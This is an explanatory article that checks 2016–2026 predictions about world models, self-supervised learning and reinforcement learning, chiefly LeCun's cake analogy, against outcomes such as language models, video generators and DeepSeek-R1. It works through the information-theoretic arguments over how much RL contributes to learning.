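# Predictions about world models and model-based reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2026, checked against outcomes

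## What was forecast and how it can be scored

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, usually given an action. Around 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. *World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber with reviving the idea for modern neural networks.

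Researchers made many forecasts about world models between 2016 and 2026. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, expected machines to learn mostly by predicting the world. Others expected agents trained inside a learned simulation to do well outside it, so that robots would need far less real-world practice. A rival group, the scaling camp, expected most progress to come from putting more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) into simple general methods. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a standard statement of that view. Critics, including LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus, predicted that language models, the scaling camp's main product, would stall.

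### A robot, a cup and the vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to push a cup onto a mark on a table. The robot's software is the agent, and the table, the cup and the arm itself are its environment. Several times a second, the agent receives an observation (a camera image) and issues an action (a motor command). The policy is the rule it uses to choose each action.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent also receives a numerical reward, such as 1 when the cup stands on the mark and 0 otherwise. The robot isn't told which push was right, so training adjusts the policy by trial and error. It tries to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

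Model-free RL improves behaviour directly from this experience. It outputs either the policy or an action-value function, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. With an action-value function, the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. The software never predicts where the cup will go.

Model-based RL also learns or uses a world model. Zidan and colleagues write the model as p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), which gives the probabilities of the next state, the next observation o and the reward, given the present state s (a summary of whatever matters for the future, such as the cup's position and speed) and an action a. OpenAI's *Kinds of RL Algorithms*, a primer from 2018, describes several uses for such a model. One is planning, in which the agent uses the model to compute the best series of pushes for the next few seconds, carries out only the first,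 and plans again from the new image. Another is practice, in which the model generates imaginary pushes and an ordinary model-free algorithm trains on them, either alone or mixed with real ones. Ha and Schmidhuber used imaginary experience alone and called it "training in the dream". Using a model is meant to improve data efficiency, so that the robot needs less experience of the real table to reach a given skill.

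The danger is model exploitation, in which a policy learns to take advantage of the model's errors. If the robot has tried few hard shoves, its model may wrongly predict that a shoved cup glides upright onto the mark. Training inside the model then favours shoving, and the resulting policy scores almost perfectly in the model but knocks over real cups. OpenAI ranks this as the biggest challenge for learned models. Errors also accumulate over time. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, in which the model predicts from a real history, from closed-loop tests, in which the policy acts on the model's own output. Many models look strong in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop ones.

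A model does not have to be learned. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, planned with rules its programmers supplied, and engineers write physics simulators for robots by hand. Successfully moving a policy from a hand-written simulator to a physical machine (sim-to-real transfer) is therefore weak evidence about learned models.

Predictive learning, also called unsupervised or self-supervised learning, needs no reward and no human labels. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) sorts learning methods by what the machine has to predict: an occasional reward in RL, a category or a few numbers provided by people in supervised learning, and any part of the input from any other part in predictive learning, such as the next frames of a video. LeCun (2019) kept the scheme but renamed "unsupervised" learning "self-supervised". The cup robot could learn this way from hours of film of people moving cups.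 It would learn to predict the coming images, or a compact description of them, but not to produce motor commands, so someone would still have to add a planner or a policy.

A language model does the same with text. It is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training, applies this task to an enormous amount of writing. It can output the advice to push the cup slowly and near the base without ever having moved anything. Developers then add further stages, including RL. Current language models are therefore hard to use as evidence for either side, because they have learned partly by prediction and partly by reward.

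The term "world model" has broadened. Yu and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense, a model that can predict what would happen if an agent took particular actions, from a broad one, any model that predicts or generates future states of the world. The distinction matters for a robot that needs to predict the effects of actions its training video doesn't show. If everyone in the video pushes a cup gently, a video predictor can learn that cups stay upright and still be useless for predicting what a shove would do.

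### Three kinds of statement

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as anything that constrains our expectation of the future. The definition is sensible, but it includes statements that differ greatly in how they can be scored.

A dated forecast names an event and a time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, grades forecasts he made eight years earlier, which use the forms "by" a year and "no earlier than" a year. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040. That forecast would be wrong if such hands were generally available before 2030 or still weren't in 2041.

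Claims about what is necessary or sufficient for intelligence mostly carry no date, so they can't be scored against a deadline. LeCun, in *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans*, calls good predictive world models "an essential component of intelligent behavior". A machine that behaves intelligently without such a model would refute this, but a defender can always reply that the machine must contain a world model, which is hard to rule out on a broad reading of the term. Claims that a recipe is sufficient for intelligence are also hard to refute, because the builder of a disappointing system can say that the recipe needed more data.

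Armstrong and Sotala's own scheme has four categories: "timelines" are dated forecasts, "plans" are sufficiency claims, "issues and metastatements" are necessity claims, and "scenarios" are conditional statements about consequences. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traced a prominent finding of the same paper, that experts predict AI no better than laypeople, to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error does not affect the taxonomy.

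The scheme does not score a research bet, meaning a commitment of effort or money, unless whoever made it also said what they expected to come of it. Zidan and colleagues cite the founding of the company Advanced Machine Intelligence, Google DeepMind's Genie models and Nvidia's Cosmos platform as signs of "an emerging consensus" that the next frontier lies in modelling the world. But funding is weak evidence of what the funder expects, since an investor may back a project that will probably fail, and a large laboratory funds rival approaches at the same time. In his 2017 slides, for example, LeCun gave RL a marginal place in learning, but also mentioned that his laboratory worked on RL and had won a 2016 contest at playing the video game Doom. Anyone who inferred his forecast from the laboratory's work would have concluded the opposite of what he believed.

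### The verdict scale

The scale has five verdicts. An invented forecast can illustrate how they differ: "By 2020 a robot will learn to push a cup from one hour of practice, by training inside a learned model."

| Verdict | When it applies | The cup forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Came true | The event happened as worded | A robot did this by the end of 2020 |
| Came true in another form | The result happened, by a route the author did not name | A robot needed only an hour, but learned by copying a person |
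| Failed | The date passed without the result, or a counterexample turned up | No robot managed it by the end of 2020 |
| Not yet due | The date lies after December 2026, or nothing has yet settled an undated claim | The forecast had said 2030 |
| Too vague to score | Nobody can say which observation would count against it | The forecast had said that robots would soon learn quickly |

The second verdict is the easiest to abuse, since almost every prediction comes true in some form, so it applies only where the result the author named did occur. The fourth verdict, "not yet due", favours forecasts without dates, because a claim that something is necessary can stay in that category indefinitely if no counterexample appears. There seems to be no clean way to avoid this, so the verdict does not count in a forecast's favour.

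The first of four rules for applying the scale is to score the author's own words. Armstrong and Sotala warn against weakening or strengthening an argument when extracting a checkable claim from it, and they cite Schopenhauer's observation that debaters broaden an opponent's thesis and narrow their own. But they weaken an argument themselves. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the milder claim that self-reference will be an issue programmers have to handle, which they find more likely to be true. They may well be right, but Lucas should get no credit for that claim because he did not make it.

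The second rule is to split bundled claims. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* quotes LeCun's most famous comparison, in which unsupervised learning is the bulk of a cake, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. The comparison makes at least one claim about prediction and another about RL, and either could be wrong without the other. The abstract of LeCun's 2016 lecture, on NeurIPS's *Predictive Learning* page, should also be split, since it calls learned predictive models both "key to significant progress" and a necessary component of model-based planning and RL. The second claim is substantive only where nobody can supply a model by hand, because model-based methods use a model by definition and AlphaZero did not have to learn its model.

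Third, a dated forecast gets two scores, one at its due date and one in December 2026. A forecast that came true three years late therefore gets a failure and then a success, which is more informative than either score alone. An undated claim gets only the December 2026 score.

The last rule is to record when forecasters regrade their own predictions. In mid-2026 Brooks marked seven of his forecasts as settled before their dates, some 18 months early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. He may be right about all seven, but on the scale above, a forecast dated 2028 is still "not yet due".

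### Hindsight and reinterpretation

People who know an outcome tend to think it was likely all along. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 participants short scenarios with two possible endings, such as a hurricane that grows stronger or weaker after researchers treat it with a chemical. Participants who had read the actual ending and been told to ignore it rated it 59% likely on average, compared with 50% among those who had not read it. When the experimenters removed the ending from the page and asked the first group again, the average fell to 49%, so people can apparently set the knowledge aside if the task helps them to. This is a practical reason to decide what a forecast meant, and what would count against it, before looking at the evidence.

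The worse problem for a scorer is how to choose which forecasts to check. A reader of Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* complained that the study probably included Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, because he had turned out to be somewhat right. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by commissioning a check on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction rather than for correct predictions. The programmer Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that every one he graded had a poor record. He then added better forecasters from memory for contrast, which he admits introduced bias.

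Reinterpretation can inflate a score after the forecast is in the sample. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct". Luu regraded the Wikipedia list behind that figure and got 7%. Luu's grades are judgements too, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences of taste, so the 86% figure must rest on very generous readings of the predictions.

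Careful forecasters do it as well. Brooks has never altered the wording of his 2018 tables, and when he relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi to allow remote human helpers, the change made his own forecast harder to satisfy. Yet he also counts language models as the "next big thing" he had expected no earlier than 2023. His table says "beyond deep learning", and language models are deep learning. (He concedes that he had no idea what the big thing would be, and that he was lucky with the date.)

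Errors in scoring forecasts about world models usually come from shifts in what the term means. A 2018 forecast about models for training agents should not get credit for a video generator from 2024. Yu and colleagues describe a related habit in current papers of using evidence for a modest claim to support a stronger one, and they rank tests from L0 to L7. A convincing video of a sliding cup belongs near the bottom, while a robot that pushes better because it trained in the model belongs at the top. Most of the older forecasts were about the second kind of result.

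### The forecasts

Almost none of the claims below came with a date, so most are scored only once, in December 2026. The forecasters are all prominent, and LeCun appears in five of the eight rows, so a hit rate computed from this list would describe a few well-known people rather than the field.

| Who | Year | Claim | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2016 | Machines will do most of their learning by prediction from raw data | None; "the next several years" for the challenge |
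| LeCun | 2016 | RL supplies only a small part of the learning | None |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | 2018 | Skills learned inside a learned model will carry over to the actual environment | None |
| OpenAI, among others | 2018 | Using a model can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs | None |
| LeCun, among others | Late 2010s | With world models, robots can learn from observation and few trials, as animals do | None |
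| Sutton and the scaling camp | 2019 onwards | Simple general methods with more computation will bring most of the progress | Mostly none |
| Marcus, LeCun and other critics | 2022 onwards | Language models will run into limits that scale does not remove | Varies |
| LeCun | 2022 | A world model is a central part of any route to general machine intelligence | None |

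## The forecast that prediction would do most of the learning

In December 2016, Yann LeCun gave a keynote titled "Predictive Learning" at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. People remember it for comparing learning to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry. LeCun argued that machines lacked common sense and would have to acquire it as he thinks babies and animals do, largely by observing the world and learning to predict it.

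In his abstract on the NeurIPS site, LeCun called predictive models key to progress and necessary for model-based planning. He wrote that the main technical difficulty was that "the world is only partially predictable", and listed adversarial training among the "new and exciting" approaches to this problem.

The talk contains three independent claims about learning. The first is that a capable machine would learn most of what it knows by predicting raw data. The second is that video and other sensory data would matter most, which LeCun did not state outright but nearly all his examples imply. The third is that uncertainty about the future was the main obstacle, and that adversarial training was a promising way to overcome it.

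### From "unsupervised" to "self-supervised"

At first LeCun used two names for the cake's largest layer. A conference report, *Highlights of NIPS 2016*, records that LeCun spoke of "predictive learning" and noted that this was really unsupervised learning. His slides from January 2017 use both terms. In February 2019, as Synced reported, he renamed the layer "self-supervised learning". Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), written by LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra, explains that the name changed because "unsupervised" wrongly suggests that the machine gets no feedback, when it gets far more than in the other kinds of learning.

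The change of name halfway through the forecast seems harmless, though such changes are a reason for suspicion. In 2016 LeCun had already defined predictive learning as predicting any part of what a machine perceives from whatever other information it has, and the January 2017 slides list missing words and missing segments of text among the examples. If anything, the new name made the forecast easier to check, because "unsupervised" also covers methods such as clustering, which sorts data into groups without predicting anything. LeCun would have had a weaker claim to credit if clustering had been the method that worked.

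### How next-token prediction met the forecast

The developers of a language model start with a very large amount of text and split it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, for example, has about 128,000 entries. The network takes the tokens so far as input and outputs a score for every entry. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which are all positive and add up to 1. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability given to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the penalty. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. For a passage x₁, …, xₙ, the total penalty is −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

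LeCun and Misra used the sentence "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna" to discuss models that fill in hidden words, but the scoring works the same way for models that predict the next word. If the first hidden word is "lion", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.01 gets 4.6. The rest of the sentence doesn't settle whether the writer chose "lion" or "cheetah", but a model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often each word appears in that position. To get those probabilities right, the model has to learn that lions and cheetahs hunt on the savanna, while cats chase mice in the kitchen. Language models learn a great deal of general knowledge this way.

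Developers then adapt the pretrained network to particular uses, which takes much less data. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues, including LeCun, take it as established that a model "largely" acquires its core capabilities in pretraining. In one experiment, they trained a model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. They trained other models on only 20 billion tokens of that material, plus 80 billion of more general data, which was either plain text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models answered questions about images better than the specialised one. In another experiment, the task was to predict what a moving robot's camera would see next. With the total held at 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once about 1% of them came from robot navigation.

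These models are fairly small and their tasks are narrow, but researchers can vary how much of the training is general prediction, and the results show that prediction accounts for most of the learning. Nobody outside the large laboratories can vary that share in a commercial language model.

The first claim came true. Every leading language model is built on pretraining on raw text, and LeCun's forecast covered text, which his abstract lists with images and videos as raw data from which machines should learn. But "most of the learning" has no agreed unit. LeCun used bits of information per training sample. Anyone who used computation instead would have to account for how much of it now goes into reinforcement learning.

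### Why text came before video

The same method works poorly on film of the cup robot. Suppose a hard shove tips the cup to the left half the time and to the right the other half, and nothing in the frames so far indicates which. A network trained to minimize the squared difference between its single predicted image and the real next image does best by outputting the average of the possible images, because the expected value of (y − ŷ)² is smallest when ŷ is the mean of y. That average shows two faint cups, one tipped each way. LeCun wrote in his slides that simple predictive learning yields the average of all plausible futures, and that the result is blurry.

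A language model can give "lion" and "cheetah" separate probabilities, so it never has to blend them into one animal. A model cannot feasibly give every possible image its own probability, because there are too many. Tong and colleagues use small frames of 224 by 224 pixels. With the usual three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possible frames has more than 362,000 digits.

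The finite vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because video can be given one too. A developer can cut each frame into patches, assign each patch a code from a finite list, and train a network to predict the codes one at a time, like words. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in *Dædalus*, LeCun says of such attempts to "tokenize the world", "Frankly, it doesn't work that well." His reason is that a video contains many details that the earlier frames do not determine. When the camera turns towards a new part of a table, for example, the grain of the wood there can't be predicted from what came before. If a network is trained to predict every detail, much of its training therefore goes towards details that it cannot predict.

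Text has less of this problem because the writer has already left out most of the detail. Tong and colleagues criticize text as "a lossy compression of reality", but that loss is probably also a large part of why text was the easier place to start.

### The adversarial answer

LeCun's favoured solution in 2016 was the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, takes the past frames and some random numbers and outputs a possible future. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated futures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce futures that the discriminator classifies as real. Blurry frames are easy to detect, so the generator has to produce a single sharp future, and different random numbers should produce different futures. In his January 2017 slides, LeCun called GANs "extremely promising" and adversarial training "the key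 to predicting under uncertainty", but acknowledged about video prediction that "we are far from a complete solution".

The blog post *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments* (2016) objected at the time that adversarial training was "patching holes" in a flawed approach. Punishing blur forces a system to make up detail that its input doesn't contain. In effect, according to the post, the system's output "does not have to be physical but has to look feasible". That describes well a fault people still criticise in video generators, in which a cup can look perfectly sharp but fall in an impossible way.

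LeCun retreated from adversarial training in stages. In *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019), he added a question mark to the slide calling it the key. Two years later, LeCun and Misra classed GANs with the methods that learn by contrasting good examples with bad ones, and judged these "very inefficient to train". An image can be wrong in too many ways for a training program to show the network all of them. By 2024, LeCun's criticism covered generative methods as a whole. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) states, "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities". He repeated the line on a slide for a talk in September 2025 (LeCun, 2025).

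The discreteness of text let plain next-token prediction work so well, but it looked like a handicap for GANs, the most fashionable method of 2016. *Highlights of NIPS 2016* reports that GANs had succeeded mostly with images because they had difficulty with discrete data, and raises the possibility that they would break through in language in 2017. The difficulty arises because a discriminator teaches a generator by indicating how to change its output slightly, and a word can't be changed slightly.

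Diffusion, a different family of methods, did the most to make generated video sharp. Tong and colleagues use a version called flow matching. During training, the program mixes a real frame z₀ with random noise ε to get zₜ = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real frame). The network takes the mixture as input and predicts the direction from noise to frame, z₀ − ε, and the penalty is again a squared error. The network still learns an average, but it avoids blur because it averages directions rather than images and produces a frame in 25 small steps. At the start, the predicted direction points towards the average of all the possible frames. After a few steps, the image resembles some of those frames more than others, so the average covers fewer and fewer of them until the process ends at one. Starting from different noise gives a different frame, so the network can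 sample possible futures without listing them.

LeCun's third claim contains a diagnosis and a remedy, which need separate scores. The diagnosis was right, at least for images and video. Methods that ignore uncertainty produce blur, and the methods that work have some way of choosing among possible futures. The same difficulty hardly arose in text, because softmax had dealt with it before anyone built a large language model. The remedy was adversarial training. The abstract's word "exciting" is too vague to score, but the claim that adversarial training was "the key" is specific enough, and it turned out to be wrong.

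### Whether the forecast changed its subject

In LeCun's favor, the forecast was unusual. At the same conference Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, gave a tutorial on applying deep learning. According to *Highlights of NIPS 2016*, Ng expected supervised learning to remain the main driver of progress for the foreseeable future. He ranked transfer learning (reusing on one task what a network has learned on another) second, ahead of unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Ng was partly right, since adapting a pretrained model is a form of transfer. But LeCun had picked the stage that would matter most, at a time when nearly all commercial systems depended on human labels. In 2024 Alex Irpan, a researcher in robot learning, judged that the cake slide had come "slightly true". He wrote that people respect the cherry but naturally care more about the cake. He thought extra computation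 was usually better used for more pretraining or supervised fine-tuning than for finding better reinforcement-learning algorithms.

The case against the forecast is that it was about machines learning by watching the world, whereas the models that succeeded learned from text. According to the January 2017 slides, machines have to learn how the world works "by observation", and the cake slide's only example of prediction is guessing the next frames of a video. That was still the slide's only example in October 2019, although another slide in the same talk listed several successful language models, including Google's BERT. Language models benefit from observations people have already made, such as that cups fall over, and thought worth writing down. A set of reading notes, *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, makes a similar point: people produce most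 text and cameras produce video, so language models copy human mental representations. On this view, the success of language models is weak evidence about whether a machine can build common sense from raw experience.

LeCun's own account supports much of this. In the *Dædalus* conversation he says of self-supervised learning, "I did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP" (natural language processing). He had not been especially interested in language. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, believing that "if we can do video, we can do everything", and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. His recollection is more credible because it counts against him, whereas people often misremember what they used to expect, usually in their own favour.

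The objection is right about video, but it doesn't undermine the first claim, because LeCun included text in both his definition and his abstract. It is also weaker than it seems on common sense. The January 2017 slides illustrate what machines were missing with a well-known puzzle sentence, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large/small". To work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, a reader has to know something about objects and containers. LeCun expected machines to get that knowledge by observing the world. Language models now resolve such sentences routinely, and the first to do so were trained only on text. Some of the common sense that was supposed to come from video therefore came from text. How much can come from text is still disputed, but it is clearly more than LeCun expected in 2016.

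### Video prediction by late 2026

Video generators have improved greatly since 2016, when they produced only a few blurry frames. The question here is whether a machine learns as much from predicting video as it does from predicting text.

As of 2024, the forecast had plainly not come true for video. Yang, Walker and colleagues observed in *Position* (2024) that language models had had significant real-world impact, while video generation remained largely limited to entertainment. They saw this as a missed opportunity, since video holds information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. A year later, a Google DeepMind paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison reported that the company's video generator Veo 3 could solve some mazes and symmetry puzzles by generating the solution frame by frame, without any training for those tasks. Models built for a particular task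 still did better, but Veo 3 was a large improvement on Veo 2. This looks like an early version of what happened with language models, which gained general abilities as a by-product of prediction.

The best controlled evidence is again from Tong and colleagues, and it is mixed. In their navigation test, a model sees four camera frames and a movement command written as text, and predicts the resulting view. A planner uses these predictions to search for moves that lead to a given goal image. The researchers trained the model on 50 billion tokens of navigation data plus another 50 billion whose type they varied. Ordinary video improved the planned routes most, more than text, captioned images or even extra navigation data. Unrelated video therefore helps a model predict the physical world, as LeCun had hoped.

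A model trained on about 520 billion tokens of text and as many of video predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model trained on the text alone, and did slightly worse on a less typical collection of writing. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data, however, consistently improved the images the model generated. If video were the richer source of learning, one would expect adding it to improve text prediction at least a little. The models were small by current standards and received only one video frame per second, and the researchers found that vision needs much more data than language, so a larger run might give a different result. The frames also passed through a pretrained image encoder whose own training had relied on language, so the model was not really learning from raw sensory data.

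That encoder is also relevant to LeCun's current position that machines should predict an abstract summary of the next frame, without the unpredictable details, rather than its pixels. Tong and colleagues got better images when the model predicted the encoder's summaries than when it worked on raw pixels, which gives him some support. But they generated the summaries by diffusion, so the paper also counts against the claim on his slides that generative prediction works only for discrete data. LeCun might answer that a model can produce good pictures without understanding what they show. He has not softened his view of pixels. In September 2026, the headline of Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a report on his talk at the computer-vision conference ECCV, described "predicting pixels" as a false problem. He now also has a commercial interest in the matter. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler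 beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company and considers language models a dead end.

Others who are optimistic about video also think its breakthrough is still to come. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, the computer scientist Vincent Sitzmann expects machines that perceive and act to have a breakthrough like the one language models have had.

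The second claim, that video and other sensory input would be the decisive data, failed because the most capable family of AI systems of the past decade got most of its general knowledge from text. A defender could argue that the claim is "not yet due" because it had no date and video may still prove decisive for robots, but an undated claim fails once there is a counterexample.

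## The claim that reinforcement learning supplies little of the learning

In slides from January 2017, LeCun ranked the three kinds of learning in his cake analogy by how much information the machine has to predict. It predicts a few bits for some samples in "pure" RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample when learning from human labels, and millions of bits per sample when learning from raw data. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) LeCun warned that the millions are "unreliable bits" and said that the comparison was not "a jab at RL", though he thought that model-free RL did not really work outside games.

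The claim was hard to dispute for several years. Starting in late 2024, developers applied RL to problems with checkable answers, and language models became far better at mathematics and programming. These gains are puzzling if RL supplies little of the learning.

### The argument on the slides

A large network has to learn the values of many parameters. LeCun quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who pointed out in 2014 that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds, which leaves about 100,000 synapses to set per second.

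Training can supply only as much information as the network's prediction targets contain. A label for one of 1,000 categories contains log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, and a reward usually contains less. Raw sensory data seems to be the only source rich enough. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, takes up about 1.2 million bits. LeCun concluded that neither predicting labels nor predicting future reward is enough.

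His caveat about unreliable bits is serious. The 1.2 million bits are the frame's size in storage, but most of the frame repeats the previous one, and much of the rest is unpredictable detail. The amount of useful information must be far lower, though nobody knows how much lower.

The argument also depends on a premise that LeCun did not state, that the amount of information a network receives is a fair measure of what it learns to do. Most of the later dispute is about this premise.

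### What a reward can carry

Suppose a language model attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. At p = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01 it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because the attempt was almost certain to fail and the result is rarely news.

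Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a text of 1,000 tokens could supply at most about 16,000 bits to a network that knew nothing. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that for most of pretraining the model can already guess so much that each token supplies only about 3 bits, or 3,000 bits for the whole text. The reward for a solution of the same length supplies at most 1 bit, or 0.08 if the model nearly always fails.

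Real attempts are much longer. Ord puts them at roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt for the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. For tasks that take a person more than an hour, he guesses a million tokens. At that length, pretraining supplies about three million times as much information per token as RL.

Dwarkesh Patel's *Bits per sample* examines how the gap depends on the model's skill. If the model gives probability p to the correct single-token answer, seeing that answer supplies −log₂ p bits, while learning only whether its own guess was right, as in RL, supplies the binary entropy H(p). At p = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits against 0.08. At one in 100,000, roughly where an untrained model starts, it is 16.6 bits against 0.0002, so RL supplies the least information when the model has the most to learn. The two are equal at p = 0.5.

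Patel goes further and plots p on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks the range where RL does well to a small part of the graph at the end of training. He does this because he thinks each tenfold improvement in p takes the same amount of computation. That seems wrong, because under the power law he appeals to, each tenfold improvement takes a constant multiple of the computation the previous one took. Most of the computation therefore goes into the later improvements, where RL has more to learn from. But he is right that RL does poorly at the beginning. An untrained network outputs random tokens and would practically never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have nothing to learn from.

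An attempt can also supply more than one bit if the developer rewards partial success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that learned to answer questions with a search tool. Two gave partial credit, and the third gave credit only for an exact match. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when the test was exact matching. The experiment used one small model and did not establish why, but it suggests that RL supplies little information partly because of how people write rewards.

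### Why the bits are not equal

Someone about to drive in a foreign country needs the one bit that tells them which side of the road to use more than the thousands of bits it would take to list the number plates on the road. Ord grants that some information is worth more than other information, bit for bit. His own example of information with little value is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He also stresses that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than it receives. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on what a model can learn from checkable tasks, makes the same distinction between delivered and usable information.

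The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can use a few bits of reward information to reinforce the steps that lead to right answers. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often 16. The training program takes each solution's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right solution gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, the effects on phrases that appear equally often in both tend to cancel out, while the effects on steps that lead to right answers accumulate. If all 16 solutions fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

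Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of an example solution, has no such filter. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that the model has to store the solution's wording along with its reasoning, because nothing in the solution indicates which of them mattered.

The researcher Beren Millidge writes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that he first agreed with Ord but changed his mind as RL kept succeeding. A developer can collect a model's own successful solutions and fine-tune the model to predict them, so that every token supplies information. If bits per token determined how well a method works, this should easily beat RL, but according to Millidge it works less well. RL can also produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. His explanation is that most of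 what next-token prediction teaches is irrelevant to any particular task and acts as noise.

Millidge overstates this when he calls the reward bit "all signal". A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still get the full reward. His account is openly speculative, and he admits in a footnote that the signal may be very variable. The test case is still strong evidence against the unstated premise, because it holds the solutions roughly fixed and changes only what the model learns from them.

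### Three ways to measure a share

RL's "share of the learning" could mean its share of the information, of the computation or of the resulting ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its reasoning models to estimate all three.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two of them. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Programs checked the model's answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in the right format. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 solutions per problem. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly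 checked its work and tried alternatives without having been shown how.

DeepSeek calls R1-Zero's training "pure" RL because it included no supervised fine-tuning, whereas LeCun used "pure" to mean that a machine learns from rewards alone.

LeCun was right about the amount of information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, or 5.3 million bits. *SFT v RL* (2025) derives a lower ceiling for a simplified problem, log₂(K + 1) bits for a group of K attempts. With groups of 16, this would reduce the total to about 1.4 million bits. V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which at Ord's 3 bits per token comes to about 44 trillion bits. Even using the higher count for RL, pretraining supplied about eight million times as much information. The rewards amounted to one bit for every 126,000 parameters, so they could not have built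 the network's knowledge from nothing.

Figures for computation give a less clear answer. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 for R1, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out that this excludes V3, the model R1 was built on. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts V3's pretraining at about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million. On these figures, everything after pretraining, including some supervised fine-tuning, made up about 5% of the total training cost.

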